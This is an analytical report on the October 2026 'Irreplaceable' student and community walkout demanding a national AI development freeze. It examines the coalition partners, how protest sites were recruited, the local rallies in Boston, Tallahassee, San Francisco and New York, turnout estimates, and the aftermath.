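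The nuclear freeze movement is more useful to the organizers as a lesson in how to build support. It began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, wrote a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because they involved technical arguments and asked one side to disarm alone. That year, activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere.

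Irreplaceable copied the simplicity of Forsberg's proposal but not its other main strength, which was that it applied to both superpowers. That avoided the objection that the other side would race ahead. The Boston organizers called for a *national* freeze on AI, which invites that objection about China. Sanders and Casar partly answer it by directing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their pause would not wait for other countries to join.

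Irreplaceable also moved faster than the nuclear movement, which had campaigned locally for almost two years before it filled Central Park. Irreplaceable called its national protest within three months of its launch, and to do so it relied heavily on organizations that already had members.

### The partners

On October 14, Irreplaceable listed 18 organizations under the words "In partnership with". By October 16, Irreplaceable had added four more, for a total of 22:

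| Main cause | Listed by October 14 | Added by October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Humans in Control, Evitable, Stop the AI Race | None |
| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future | None |
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders | Campus Climate Network |
| Labor and consumers | National Nurses United, Public Citizen | None |
| Community and women's groups | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, 18 Million Rising, Women's March, UltraViolet | New York Communities for Change |
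| Other | Everyday People, Schools Drop ICE | Generation Common Good, Center for Organizing |

Irreplaceable listed the partners by name but did not include statements about why they had joined, so for most of them the reasons have to be inferred from their other campaigns.

The reasons are clearest for the AI groups. Stop the AI Race and Evitable had marched together in San Francisco in July, and a government freeze would go further than the conditional pause they had demanded there. Humans in Control has the most developed strategy of the three. Its long-term goal is an international agreement that bans anyone from developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it, and that lets countries check each other's compliance. Its more immediate goal is for the winner of the 2028 presidential election to act on AI in early 2029, so it concentrates on states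 that vote early in the primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who are still forming their views.

On August 10, Jon Warnow took over as executive director of Humans in Control from its founder, Vael Gates, who thought the group now needed someone with more organizing experience. Warnow had co-founded 350.org, a climate group, and helped organize the People's Climate March. Paid staff at Humans in Control train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group acknowledges that this might not work and says it is too early to know whether the volunteers will stay and run teams without close supervision. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, a target of the protests, but refuses them from founders and top executives.

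In its appeal for volunteers, the group promoted a separate day of action on November 14, the "AI Reality Check", when people across the country would give presentations on the risks of AI. A freeze was not its main project that autumn, but the group could support the October protests with little extra effort while keeping its own slower plan.

Gen-Z for Change works through young people with large followings on social media, while Voters of Tomorrow and Blue Future try to get young people involved in elections. All three were natural partners for a protest held largely on campuses. Students also have a direct interest in what AI does to entry-level jobs, which may be another reason the groups joined, though this is a guess.

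The climate groups had worked on the issue for longer, mainly by targeting data centers. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes an earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and says that more than 200 advocacy groups, led by a national environmental organization, had taken up the issue the previous December. A freeze on AI development could reduce demand for new data centers, so these groups could support it without taking a position on superintelligence. Personal ties may also have helped, since both Ornstein and Warnow came from climate activism.

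National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses, has criticized hospitals for using AI in place of nurses' own judgment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and two other organizations were collecting signatures for a separate campaign against attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports more than 25,000 so far. That campaign opposed what it called a "freeze" on state and local regulation. A group can support both stopping AI development and protecting state AI laws, but Public Citizen's own campaign would let development continue under state rules.

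Make the Road States organizes immigrant and working-class communities, and Women's March and UltraViolet campaign for women's rights. Irreplaceable's complaint that AI companies are "surveilling our communities" would matter most to immigrant groups. Sexual deepfakes are an obvious concern for women's groups, and both issues involve existing AI rather than future models.

A listing shows that an organization was willing to be associated with the protest, but not that it recruited anyone. Stop the AI Race clearly did more, because its organizer Max Blair spoke at the San Francisco rally. For most of the others, the listing is the main public sign of their involvement. The list also omits groups that did work locally. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston protest but was not a national partner, and Dream Defenders, a Florida group, was absent from both versions of the list.

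### One demand for many complaints

The alliance's members want different things, and Irreplaceable is open about this. It told supporters that they should not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits, a list that covers the concerns of nearly every type of partner.

A freeze would help some partners more than others. People who fear extinction would get most of what they want, at least for a while, because the danger they fear comes from more powerful systems that companies have yet to build. A nurse whose hospital already uses AI would get much less, because the hospital could keep using it. Employers could also keep replacing workers with existing models, and government agencies could keep using existing tools for surveillance. Data centers would still need power and water to run existing models. Partners with these concerns would benefit mainly from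 the rules that Congress is supposed to write during the freeze, and they would depend on their allies to care about those rules too.

The organizers argue that AI companies gain when their critics stay divided. Irreplaceable's plan opens with the claim that "Big AI is betting that our anger stays fragmented". A town that objects to a data center can delay one building, and a union can bargain with one employer, but neither can get a federal law passed alone. Humans in Control thinks the main obstacle to AI safeguards is a lack of political will, and it talks to the public about jobs, data centers, scams and surveillance as well as the risk of losing control of AI. It connects these subjects by arguing that the companies developing the technology should not be the ones making such large decisions.

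This answer is reasonable for a day of protest. People can want the same thing for different reasons, as they did in the nuclear freeze movement. According to Lovely, it brought together radical pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions, and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget. They did not have to agree on much because Forsberg had already specified what the freeze would stop.

By that standard, Irreplaceable's coalition was narrower and its demand less precise. Nearly all the partners with a clear political leaning were progressive, although Humans in Control calls itself cross-partisan. None of the partners was recognizably religious, whereas Lovely cites a history of the nuclear freeze that names religious groups as the movement's most significant backers. The partners had also agreed to the word "freeze" before anyone had publicly settled what it covered.

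The partners' differences would become harder to ignore if the protesters began to succeed. Suppose a company offered to pay for its own power, recycle its water and promise not to replace nurses, in exchange for permission to train its next model. Some partners would have good reasons to accept, but Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race would have to refuse because the offer does nothing about the risk of losing control of AI. If Congress instead banned superintelligence and did nothing else, the nurses and the climate groups would still have most of their complaints.

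## How the sites were recruited and coordinated

Irreplaceable had a date and a slogan for the walkout before it had confirmed the sites. In late August, its home page asked visitors to donate and join the movement, but the menu did not yet mention a walkout. By October 14, six days before the protests, the group had a page for the event that listed no locations. "Sites are being confirmed now," Irreplaceable wrote, promising to tell anyone who signed up which one was nearest.

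### From a petition to a map

Visitors on October 14 could sign the petition for a freeze or sign up for the walkout. Both buttons led to forms on Irreplaceable's own website. Either form gives the group a way to contact people who agree with the demand, and the walkout form also shows who might turn up. If the forms asked for a postal code, as such forms usually do, Irreplaceable could also see where it had enough people for a protest and look for someone there to lead it.

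Two days later, Irreplaceable had added a map and a list of places, sorted by state, to the page. The buttons at the top now read "Host a new walkout" and "Find a walkout near you". Below the list, Irreplaceable invited people who saw nothing nearby to host a walkout themselves. The links for hosts led to a form on Mobilize, a platform that progressive campaigns and nonprofits use to post events and sign up volunteers.

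October 16 was late to be looking for hosts. A student who found the form that Friday had a weekend and one day of classes to choose a meeting place and persuade people to come. Stop the AI Race's short-notice march in September had drawn only a small crowd.

The form was probably not the main source of sites. The word "confirmed" suggests that Irreplaceable was already in touch with people in particular places by October 14, and its page listed 22 sites two days later. Some recruiting happened in person. Registration for the October 13 workshop at MIT, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, was open to students, postdocs, staff, faculty and guests. The registration form asked how they had heard about the event, and the choices included posters, group emails, messages to dormitories and word of mouth. MIT was on Irreplaceable's list three days after the workshop.

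The people who ran the workshop were also recruiting for their own group. Their form asked whether participants wanted ongoing involvement in "our action network", possibly in a leadership role. The walkout could therefore bring new members to a local group as well as new names to the national one.

### How the work was divided

An organization on Mobilize can open a campaign under its own name and let volunteers add events to it. Irreplaceable did this for the walkout, so anyone who filled in the hosting form created an event in its "freeze-ai" campaign.

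Under this arrangement, the national group supplies what every site shares, which here meant the date, the slogan, the demand and the sign-up. The host, who knows the place, finds out where people can gather and whether the college requires a permit, then finds speakers and a crowd. Each new site adds almost no work for the national group, so a small staff can call protests in dozens of towns that none of them has visited.

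The drawback is that the national group knows little about what it has organized. It can check an event before publishing it, but it can't easily tell whether the host will bring 50 people or nobody. Hosts can also drop out, or change the message to suit their own campus. White (2026) reports in *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* that students there were concerned about surveillance, privacy and future jobs. Irreplaceable raises all of these concerns too, but White doesn't list the danger of human extinction among the students' concerns, though it fills much of Irreplaceable's walkout page.

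In return, hosts got a better chance of press coverage, because a national event gives local reporters a reason to cover a small protest. A few dozen students who walked out over AI on their own might not have made the evening news. White, News 12 and NewsRadio 560 WHYN all called the walkout "nationwide" in their headlines.

The national group keeps the contacts of people who sign up through its page, even if the local protest is tiny. Irreplaceable's task for 2026 was to build a base of supporters, so this list may have mattered more to it than the size of any one crowd. A host who wants to keep working with the same people has to collect their names separately, as the MIT group did, or ask the national group for them.

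Some sites didn't depend on a volunteer who had found a form. Jeremy Ornstein led the San Francisco rally for Irreplaceable. KQED calls him an organizer, a term that could describe either paid staff or a volunteer. The Massachusetts AI Action Network, a local group, sponsored the Boston rally. A group like this already has members who can share the work, which makes a deadline of a few days much easier to meet.

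National groups that use this method often train their hosts on a video call and send them a guide with sample posters and a draft press release. Irreplaceable's links for hosts went directly to the event form, so any training it gave them probably came after they registered. A host who registered on October 16 had only four days before the protests.

Signs of press work are clearer, at least in Boston. Boston 25 News attributed most of its October 18 preview to "organizers". Two days later, WHYN named the same seven colleges in the same order and described the speakers' topics in nearly the same words. Either both newsrooms worked from one announcement or WHYN took its text from the earlier story. Any announcement could have come from Irreplaceable or from the local sponsor, so the similarity is weak evidence of how much the national group helped.

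### The list of October 16

The October 16 list has 22 sites in 12 states and Washington, DC. Nineteen are colleges or universities, and the other three are "community walkouts" in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. The campuses range from large state universities, such as Michigan and Wisconsin, to smaller ones, such as Salisbury University in Maryland. None is a high school or workplace, although workers could have joined the community walkouts.

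Of the 22 sites, five are in Massachusetts, four in Maryland, and two each in Michigan and Rhode Island. None are in California, Texas, Florida or New York, the four most populous states. This looks more like the work of a few local networks than of an open sign-up form, which would probably have produced more sites in the largest states.

Every entry has the note "Details coming soon", so four days before the protest, a student at Wellesley College could see that Wellesley was taking part but not when or where to go. On October 18, Boston 25 News reported that students from Wellesley and six other institutions would gather outside the Massachusetts State House in Boston from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m.

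All 22 "Sign up" links also led to the same event on Mobilize. Normally each host would have a separate event, with its own time, address and list of participants. Sharing one event let Irreplaceable publish its list before the hosts had settled anything, and let people register immediately. But someone then had to work out which site each person meant and pass on the details. The shared event also makes the list weaker evidence that each site had a host. Irreplaceable could list a site without having a host there, whereas a separate event would show that somebody had at least filled in a form for that place.

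The missing states are harder to explain, because protests did take place in California, New York and Florida. Some of those sites may have joined after October 16. Local groups may also have planned protests without asking to be listed.

Alternatively, the archived copy of the page may be incomplete. It contains the message "Loading the walkouts…", which suggests that the page fetched some entries separately. The copy can't simply have been cut short, because the list is roughly alphabetical and runs from Arkansas to Wisconsin, with the missing states in between. But if the page loaded finished events from Mobilize and kept a fixed list of unfinished ones, the copy could easily have saved only the unfinished ones. That would explain why all 22 entries lack details, and it would mean that the best-prepared sites are missing.

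This is a guess about how the page worked, but it would be a little surprising if no New York site was planned. By October 14, Irreplaceable's page had a 2026 photograph of protesters in New York with signs reading "Humans Are Irreplaceable", and New York Communities for Change had joined the partners by October 16. A coalition with supporters and a member organization in the country's largest city would normally plan something there.

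### How many sites there were

The usual figure for the whole protest comes from KQED, which reported that activists rallied across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses". This probably means 50 cities and campuses combined, since the October 16 list covered only 19 towns, though it could mean 50 cities plus some number of campuses. Neither reading supports a claim that the protests reached more than 50 cities.

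KQED gives the number without saying who counted. Its reporter was at one rally in San Francisco and could hardly have checked the others, so the number probably came from Irreplaceable, which ran the national sign-up. Organizers know best how many hosts have registered, but they have an obvious reason to count generously, and a count of registrations includes any site where nobody turned up.

Growth from 22 sites to 50 in four days is plausible. The July data center protests grew almost tenfold after they were announced, although that took about a month. If the October 16 copy is incomplete, Irreplaceable had fewer than 28 sites left to add. But the Boston organizers told Boston 25 News on October 18 that theirs was one of "several similar events planned in major cities", which is an oddly modest way to describe a protest at 50 sites.

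A count from the bottom up gets a little more than halfway to 50:

| Evidence | Places | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable's list of October 16 | 19 campuses and three community walkouts | 22 |
| Organizers named them to Boston 25 News on October 18 | Harvard, Tufts | 2 |
| Local news reported a protest there on October 20 | San Francisco, SUNY Purchase, Fordham, Florida A&M | 4 |
| KQED mentioned the city but no exact location | Los Angeles | 1 |

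That brings the number of named places to 29, leaving 21 of KQED's 50 unnamed. Reporters described protests at four of the 29, in San Francisco, at SUNY Purchase and Fordham University in New York, and at Florida A&M in Tallahassee. None of these four was on the October 16 list. For most of the places on the list, such as Leesburg or the University of Central Oklahoma, it shows only that Irreplaceable expected a protest. Reporters could easily miss a walkout by ten students, so four is a minimum and the real number of protests was probably a good deal higher.

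There were also fewer protests than places. All five Massachusetts campuses on the October 16 list were to send students to the State House rally, so the 22 entries represented at most 18 separate gatherings, unless students also rallied on their own campuses first. Harvard and Tufts were to join the same rally, so if Irreplaceable counted all seven institutions toward the 50, there were at most 44 gatherings.

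It is also unclear what should count as part of the walkout. On October 20, students at San Diego State University protested at their student union with signs about a wide range of AI concerns. Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reports that they wanted the California State University system to end a three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI. This could have been a walkout site with a local demand or a separate protest on the same day. The table leaves out this protest because canceling one university contract would not freeze AI development.

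Even 50 places would be modest for a national student protest. Twelve days earlier, students at more than 200 campuses had walked out against sexual violence, according to Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026). That number may well come from organizers too. The walkout followed an alleged rape at Cornell University that had gained national attention, and students could join without first agreeing on a policy. Still, it shows that American students could organize on a much larger scale that month, and that Irreplaceable's 22 partners and national sign-up had reached only a small share of the campuses where a walkout was possible.

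## The Boston walkout and its organizers

The Massachusetts AI Action Network, the local sponsor in Boston, was inviting people to meetings by May 2026, about three months before the national group, Irreplaceable, launched. It therefore did not begin as a local branch of Irreplaceable, although the two groups worked on the same protest.

### The Massachusetts AI Action Network

The network also goes by the shorter name MA AI Action. Boston 25 News links the longer name to the same website that MA AI Action gives in one of its announcements.

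MA AI Action, which would sponsor a rally for students from seven colleges in October, began with small, conventional activities. By May, it had announced a meetup in Cambridge, inviting "fellow Bostonians" to learn about current AI regulation and then write to and call their representatives. Both beginners and AI experts were welcome. By June, it had announced a second meetup, a one-hour workshop at the Boston Public Library to "define our vision and next steps", which suggests that the group was still deciding what it wanted. At one point, four people had registered for the workshop, though more may have signed up later.

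The same person hosted both meetups and gave only a first name and no title. That person may have led the network or only volunteered to run its meetings. Neither announcement gives a founding date, a list of leaders or a funding source.

The network wanted ordinary people to "have a real say" in how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. Irreplaceable later made "a say" the first of its three demands. The phrase is too common to show that one group influenced the other, but the shared goal shows why they could easily work together. Neither meetup announcement mentions a freeze, superintelligence or human extinction, so the October demand went well beyond what the network had asked for in the spring.

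Irreplaceable listed New York Communities for Change as a partner even though it also works in a single state, so the network's local focus doesn't fully explain why it was missing from the list. Perhaps Irreplaceable approached the partners for their names and members, and dealt with the network only as the organizer of one rally.

### The workshops at MIT

The network may also have been involved in the MIT workshops that helped recruit for the walkout. On October 13, participants could join an "action network", which is similar to the network's name. But many activists use that term for any group of volunteers, and the September announcement for the workshop series doesn't name the network.

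The September 25 session of *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* shows what AI activists at MIT were working on less than a month before the walkout. MIT's Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life listed it as a one-hour lunchtime event on three campaigns in Massachusetts:

- The first supported Amendment 471, a state measure that the workshop organizers said had the strongest language on AI regulation in the country. They wanted the legislature to pass it.
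- The second concerned Governor Maura Healey's decision in February 2026 to introduce ChatGPT across the state's executive branch. The organizers said that no other state had done this and that citizens had been given no say. They demanded transparency and citizen oversight.
- The third opposed a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in Congress, that would override state AI laws for three years. They wanted Trahan to drop it.

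The first and third campaigns depend on each other, because a federal law that overrides state AI laws could make a new Massachusetts law useless. Unlike the freeze, all three campaigns have a nearby decision-maker who could grant the demand. Healey could publish the terms on which state employees use ChatGPT, and Trahan could withdraw a draft. But Trahan's district is centered on Lowell, northwest of Boston, so most students living near MIT could not threaten to vote against her.

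The three campaigns gave the walkout's organizers an audience that already thought the public had too little control over AI. But none of the campaigns would stop a company from training a more powerful model, and someone could support all three and still think a freeze went too far.

The workshop organizers also told participants that action by just 3.5% of the population had "always led to serious political change". This 3.5% rule comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. It is weaker than the announcement suggests, because Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, not campaigns for a particular regulation, and later identified exceptions, including the failed 2011 uprising in Bahrain.

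The rule's threshold of 3.5% of the population is also very high, at about 250,000 people in Massachusetts and about 12 million nationally. The walkout could at best have been an early step toward those numbers. If the organizers took the rule seriously, they should have cared less about the rally's size than about whether attendees would bring others next time.

### The plan for October 20

The organizers told Boston 25 News that they expected a single rally outside the State House to draw students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley College, UMass and Tufts, as well as professors, workers and other community members.

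A single rally made sense in Boston because the State House is a short walk from Park Street station, where the subway lines that serve MIT, Harvard, Tufts, Boston University and Northeastern meet. Ten students from each of five campuses would make a visible crowd together but would hardly be noticed on their own campuses. Getting there and back between classes was harder for students from Wellesley, which is well outside the city. Boston 25 News does not specify whether "UMass" means the Boston campus, a few miles from the State House, or the main campus in Amherst, about 90 miles away.

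The State House was a better place to press the Massachusetts campaigns than the national freeze, because the governor and legislature there could act on the ChatGPT contract and Amendment 471 but could not impose the freeze that protesters were calling for. The election for governor was two weeks later, so candidates had a reason to listen, but the legislature normally ends its formal sessions in July of an election year.

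Professors may have helped organize the walkout. Both students and professors "plan walkout" in the headline of *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026), a preview for Boston's public broadcaster GBH, though this could mean only that professors intended to join. The MIT workshops were open to faculty and staff, so professors could have been involved from an early stage.

The "black box" in the headline is a common term for a system whose workings people cannot see or understand. It can refer to AI models, which even their developers understand poorly, or to the companies, which keep much of their work secret. The two problems need different solutions. A law could force a company to disclose how it tests its models, but it could not make researchers understand the models better. A freeze might give them more time to try, if it still allowed safety research.

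Adame says the protest is meant to raise awareness of the risks that AI poses to the community and to people's lives and jobs. This is much easier to achieve than a freeze. Two Boston newsrooms had covered the plans by the evening before the rally, so the organizers had raised some awareness by then. The organizers also told Boston 25 News that the big technology companies were building more powerful systems too quickly and with too little public oversight. Better oversight could address part of that complaint without a freeze, while the objection to speed is closer to the demand for a freeze.

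### From the plan to the day itself

The previews are good evidence of what the organizers intended, but not of how many people came or who spoke. Even NewsRadio 560 WHYN's October 20 brief describes students as "planning to join" the walkout that day and gives no crowd count. Neither WHYN nor Boston 25 News names a student, professor or speaker, or includes a response from a university, legislator or AI company.

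The photographs used by Boston 25 News and WHYN provide no evidence about the Boston walkout because both were taken in New York. Boston 25 News used one of a small group outside City Hall on October 5, before a city council hearing on AI safety. WHYN used one of an actors' union picket line.

The list of seven colleges is also a weak guide to turnout. The colleges have well over 100,000 students in total, but the list would be accurate even if only one student from each had attended. Boston may have drawn a larger crowd than San Francisco or SUNY Purchase because it brought several campuses together, though students had to travel to the State House rather than just step outside their classrooms.

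A crowd count would not show how many people walked out, either, because many students have no class at 1 p.m. on a Tuesday, when the rally was due to begin. Students who went to the State House in their free time gave up less than those who left a lecture. To measure the walkout, someone would have had to ask the protesters what they were missing.

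## Organizers in Florida, San Francisco and New York, and what the groups did next

In San Francisco, one of Irreplaceable's organizers led the rally. In Tallahassee, the walkout seems to have involved Dream Defenders, a Florida group with long experience of student protest. Students at two colleges in New York also walked out, and News 12 credited only the national group. Reporters described small crowds in San Francisco and at SUNY Purchase.

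### Florida A&M and Dream Defenders

Students at Florida A&M, a historically Black public university in Tallahassee, joined the walkout on October 20. White, who covered it for the local television station WTXL, tagged the story "Dream Defenders" as well as "national day of action". Dream Defenders was therefore probably involved, but the tag doesn't show how. The group could have organized the walkout, or some of its members could have spoken or just attended.

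Dream Defenders campaigns against police violence and mass imprisonment. Phillip Agnew, a Florida A&M graduate, and other young activists founded it in 2012 after neighborhood watch volunteer George Zimmerman shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old, in Sanford, Florida. Police had not arrested Zimmerman, so that April the activists marched about 40 miles from Daytona Beach to Sanford and blocked the entrance to the police station.

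The group held its best-known protest after a jury acquitted Zimmerman in July 2013. Members occupied the Florida Capitol, about a mile from the university, for 31 days, calling for a special session of the legislature on racial profiling, school discipline and the state's "stand your ground" self-defense law. Governor Rick Scott refused to call one. The protest won the group national attention and a hearing on the self-defense law, which the speaker of the state House had promised, but that autumn a House panel voted down a bill to repeal the law.

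Dream Defenders had been organizing students in Tallahassee for more than a decade before Irreplaceable launched. Irreplaceable had not listed the group as a partner by October 16, so it probably took part only locally, as the Massachusetts AI Action Network did in Boston.

The students' main concerns were surveillance, privacy and future jobs. Surveillance fits Dream Defenders' usual work, because American police forces use AI to match faces and search large collections of personal data. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 facial recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person.

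Students at Florida A&M also had a dispute with their campus police. Three days after the walkout, McMorris (2026) reported in *FAMU Students Protest Campus Police Partnership With ICE* that student organizers were planning a protest at homecoming. They wanted campus police to end their 287(g) agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), under which ICE authorizes local officers to do some of its immigration enforcement. Different students may have organized the two protests, but students on a campus whose police work with ICE would understandably worry about what the authorities can find out about them.

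The demand about ICE was also much easier to meet than a freeze, because a university can withdraw from a 287(g) agreement but can't stop AI development. A public university in Florida that withdrew would, however, risk a fight with state leaders who favor such agreements.

### San Francisco

The San Francisco protest was part of the national walkout but looked more like an ordinary rally. About two dozen people, whom KQED describes as Bay Area activists rather than students, gathered outside an OpenAI office in the Bayview district. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", which is similar to Irreplaceable's demand for "a say".

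Jeremy Ornstein, who led the rally for Irreplaceable, started out in climate activism. In December 2018, activists occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the incoming House speaker, to demand a Green New Deal. Good Morning America (2018) quoted one of them, an 18-year-old named Jeremy Ornstein: "We're fighting for survival and we're also fighting for dignity." He is almost certainly the same person, since NBC News reported that Ornstein became a key organizer that year in the Sunrise Movement, the group behind the occupation. Ornstein was later a student organizer. In *Jeremy Ornstein on the Sunrise Movement, Student Activism, and Climate Justice*, Whitten interviewed him for Harvard's student radio station about how he balanced activism with his studies.

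Ornstein told Between the Lines, a radio newsmagazine, that activists held a sit-in at Pelosi's office to expose the gap between what they thought climate change required and what Democratic leaders were planning. They hoped this would pressure the leadership and get ordinary members of Congress to support the stronger plan. He described the Green New Deal as a way to decarbonize the economy within ten years while creating jobs.

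Irreplaceable's campaign resembles this in two ways. It quotes AI executives on the dangers of their own products, which shows that they are building something they fear. It also links a threat to human survival with worries about work, much as the Green New Deal did. Ornstein may have brought these ideas with him, though Sunrise was itself a partner and many activists use similar methods.

The 2018 activists targeted Pelosi, who led the party they wanted to change and needed the support of its younger voters and members of Congress. The San Francisco protesters targeted OpenAI, which could stop its own work but could not stop its competitors or pass a federal law. Their demand was meant for Congress, and the city was two weeks away from electing Pelosi's successor there. A rally outside a candidate's office might have put more pressure on someone who could vote for a freeze, but a rally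 outside an AI company's office makes the subject of the protest obvious to reporters and passers-by.

Max Blair of Stop the AI Race also spoke. His group had held its own rally in the city on September 17, which also drew about two dozen people. Irreplaceable had several weeks to prepare, 21 other partners and a national event to attract attention, yet the San Francisco crowd was no larger than the one Stop the AI Race had gathered at short notice a month earlier. Many of the same people may have come to both. Both protests were on weekdays, which probably reduced turnout, since Hunter saw hundreds of people at the group's Saturday march in July.

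### SUNY Purchase and Fordham

News 12 reported that the protest at SUNY Purchase drew dozens of students from different majors. The college has fewer than 4,000 students, so a crowd of 40 would be about 1% of them, a much larger share than two dozen people would be of San Francisco's population. Students also walked out at Fordham University in New York City.

News 12 does not name a local organizer at either college. One student at Purchase could have registered the protest with Irreplaceable and invited friends and classmates. New York Communities for Change, one of the national partners, could also have helped.

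The students who spoke to News 12 were worried about their own education and careers. A senior whose studies include computer science was concerned that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs for graduates. Another senior complained that people need AI to write even basic essays. A Fordham freshman called AI dangerous and unregulated.

A freeze would do little about the essays, because students could keep using existing AI models. Rules about use would be more relevant. News 12 had reported in September that New York City's schools were banning student use of generative AI through eighth grade, and a college could move more of its writing into supervised exams. On jobs, Governor Kathy Hochul had launched feedback sessions in August for workers affected by AI. These measures were modest, but each directly addressed one of the students' complaints.

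News 12 also describes the organizers as wanting an "AI freeze" and the students as calling for stronger regulation and new guardrails. The difference may just be the reporter's choice of words, but quite possibly many students came because they wanted AI companies to follow stricter rules, and had no firm view on whether development should stop first. Irreplaceable could count such students as participants but could not safely assume they would support the Sanders-Casar bill.

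### How many people took part

The two crowds allow a rough guess at total national turnout. If the Boston rally is counted only once, the named places held 23 gatherings and KQED's 50 places held about 44.

| Gatherings | Average crowd | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 23, only the named places | 15 | About 350 |
| 44, from KQED's figure | 25, about the size of the San Francisco rally | About 1,100 |
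| 44, from KQED's figure | 60, a generous reading of "dozens" | About 2,600 |

The middle estimate seems the most reasonable. Boston alone could have drawn several hundred people, which would raise the total. But reporters tend to go to protests where organizers expect a decent crowd, so the protests they skipped were probably smaller on average. A total of 5,000 would require either a very large rally in Boston or several big protests that most of the press missed. By comparison, earlier that month hundreds of students at UCLA alone had walked out in the protests against sexual violence.

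Low turnout is a particular problem for Irreplaceable because the group says numbers are its main advantage. Its plan ends by contrasting the AI companies' money with the movement's size: "there are a lot more of us." The group also hoped to bring in millions of people in 2026. Even the highest turnout estimate in the table is less than 0.3% of a million, but signing a petition would presumably count too, so the turnout doesn't prove that the group missed its goal.

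The crowds also suggest that most partners brought few members. The California affiliate of National Nurses United has about 100,000 members and is based in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco. If one member in a thousand had come to the rally, about 100 nurses would have been there, four times the whole crowd. Nurses often can't leave a shift, and the union may never have asked them to come. But a partner's total membership is a poor guide to how many people Irreplaceable can bring to a protest.

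Ornstein's career offers the best reason not to dismiss small protests. In November 2018, roughly 200 Sunrise activists held a sit-in at Pelosi's office. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress, joined them, and the press covered it widely. Within three months she introduced a resolution for a Green New Deal, though the Senate refused to advance it in March 2019. The small group put the issue on the national agenda because they chose a good moment and had an ally in Congress.

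Irreplaceable had some of the same advantages. Sanders and Casar had already announced a bill, and AI insiders' warnings were in the news. But it spread its supporters over dozens of places, so no single protest was large or dramatic enough to become a national story. Spreading out got the group local news coverage in places as far apart as Tallahassee and the New York suburbs, and a chance to find people there who might organize again. This was a sensible approach for a group still building a base. Whether it worked depends on how many of the hosts and participants stayed involved, which crowd counts don't measure.

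### After October 20

The midterm elections were on November 3, two weeks after the walkout. Irreplaceable's plan had not mentioned them, and the group did not intend to start pressing candidates until 2028.

Leaving the 2026 Senate campaigns out of the plan is a weakness. Senators elected that year serve until January 2033, so voters were choosing about a third of the Senate that Irreplaceable wants to pass its law in 2029. A group that launched in August could not have influenced many races by November, and it may have wanted to avoid taking sides before it had supporters to offer candidates. It could have worked on some campaigns without listing them in its plan. But the walkout would have been a natural time to ask every Senate candidate for a position on the freeze.

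It is unclear how much Irreplaceable had done by early December on the federal agenda it planned to write with its coalition in 2027.

In Florida, students were also campaigning against ICE. Heredia (2026), in *Students across Florida protest university partnerships with ICE*, reported on November 9 that Florida was the only state where university police were working with the agency on immigration enforcement. At Florida International University in Miami, students chanted and held signs against the partnership. Schools Drop ICE is one of Irreplaceable's partners, so the two causes shared some support. But they also compete for students' time, and a student worried about surveillance could reasonably decide that the campus police are the more urgent problem.

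Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* on November 13 that four nonprofits had sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to freeze the development of frontier AI. The nonprofits based their case on the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe. The lawsuit can't be credited to Irreplaceable or its partners just because it shares the word "freeze" with the protests, since by November anyone who wanted AI development to stop might have used it.

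The lawsuit is another way to pursue the protesters' aim. It is more specific than their slogan because it names five companies and covers only the most capable models. A judge could also act without waiting for Congress. But American courts usually require plaintiffs to show that the defendant has harmed them or is about to, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen. Cyberattacks are probably the stronger argument, because AI agents had already broken into computer systems and victims can prove their losses. Even a complete victory would leave other companies, including those in China, free to continue.

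The next day, November 14, there were marches in San Francisco and other cities. Stop AI, a separate group not among Irreplaceable's listed partners, probably organized them. The two groups also use different methods. KQED reported that one member of Stop AI went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Irreplaceable hopes to recruit parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, many of whom would not want to be associated with that.

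Humans in Control, a partner, had planned its quieter "AI Reality Check" presentations for the same Saturday. Some October protesters may well have joined the marches instead, especially in San Francisco, where the activist groups are small and many members probably know each other. But that would have been their own decision and would not make the marches a second action by the October coalition.
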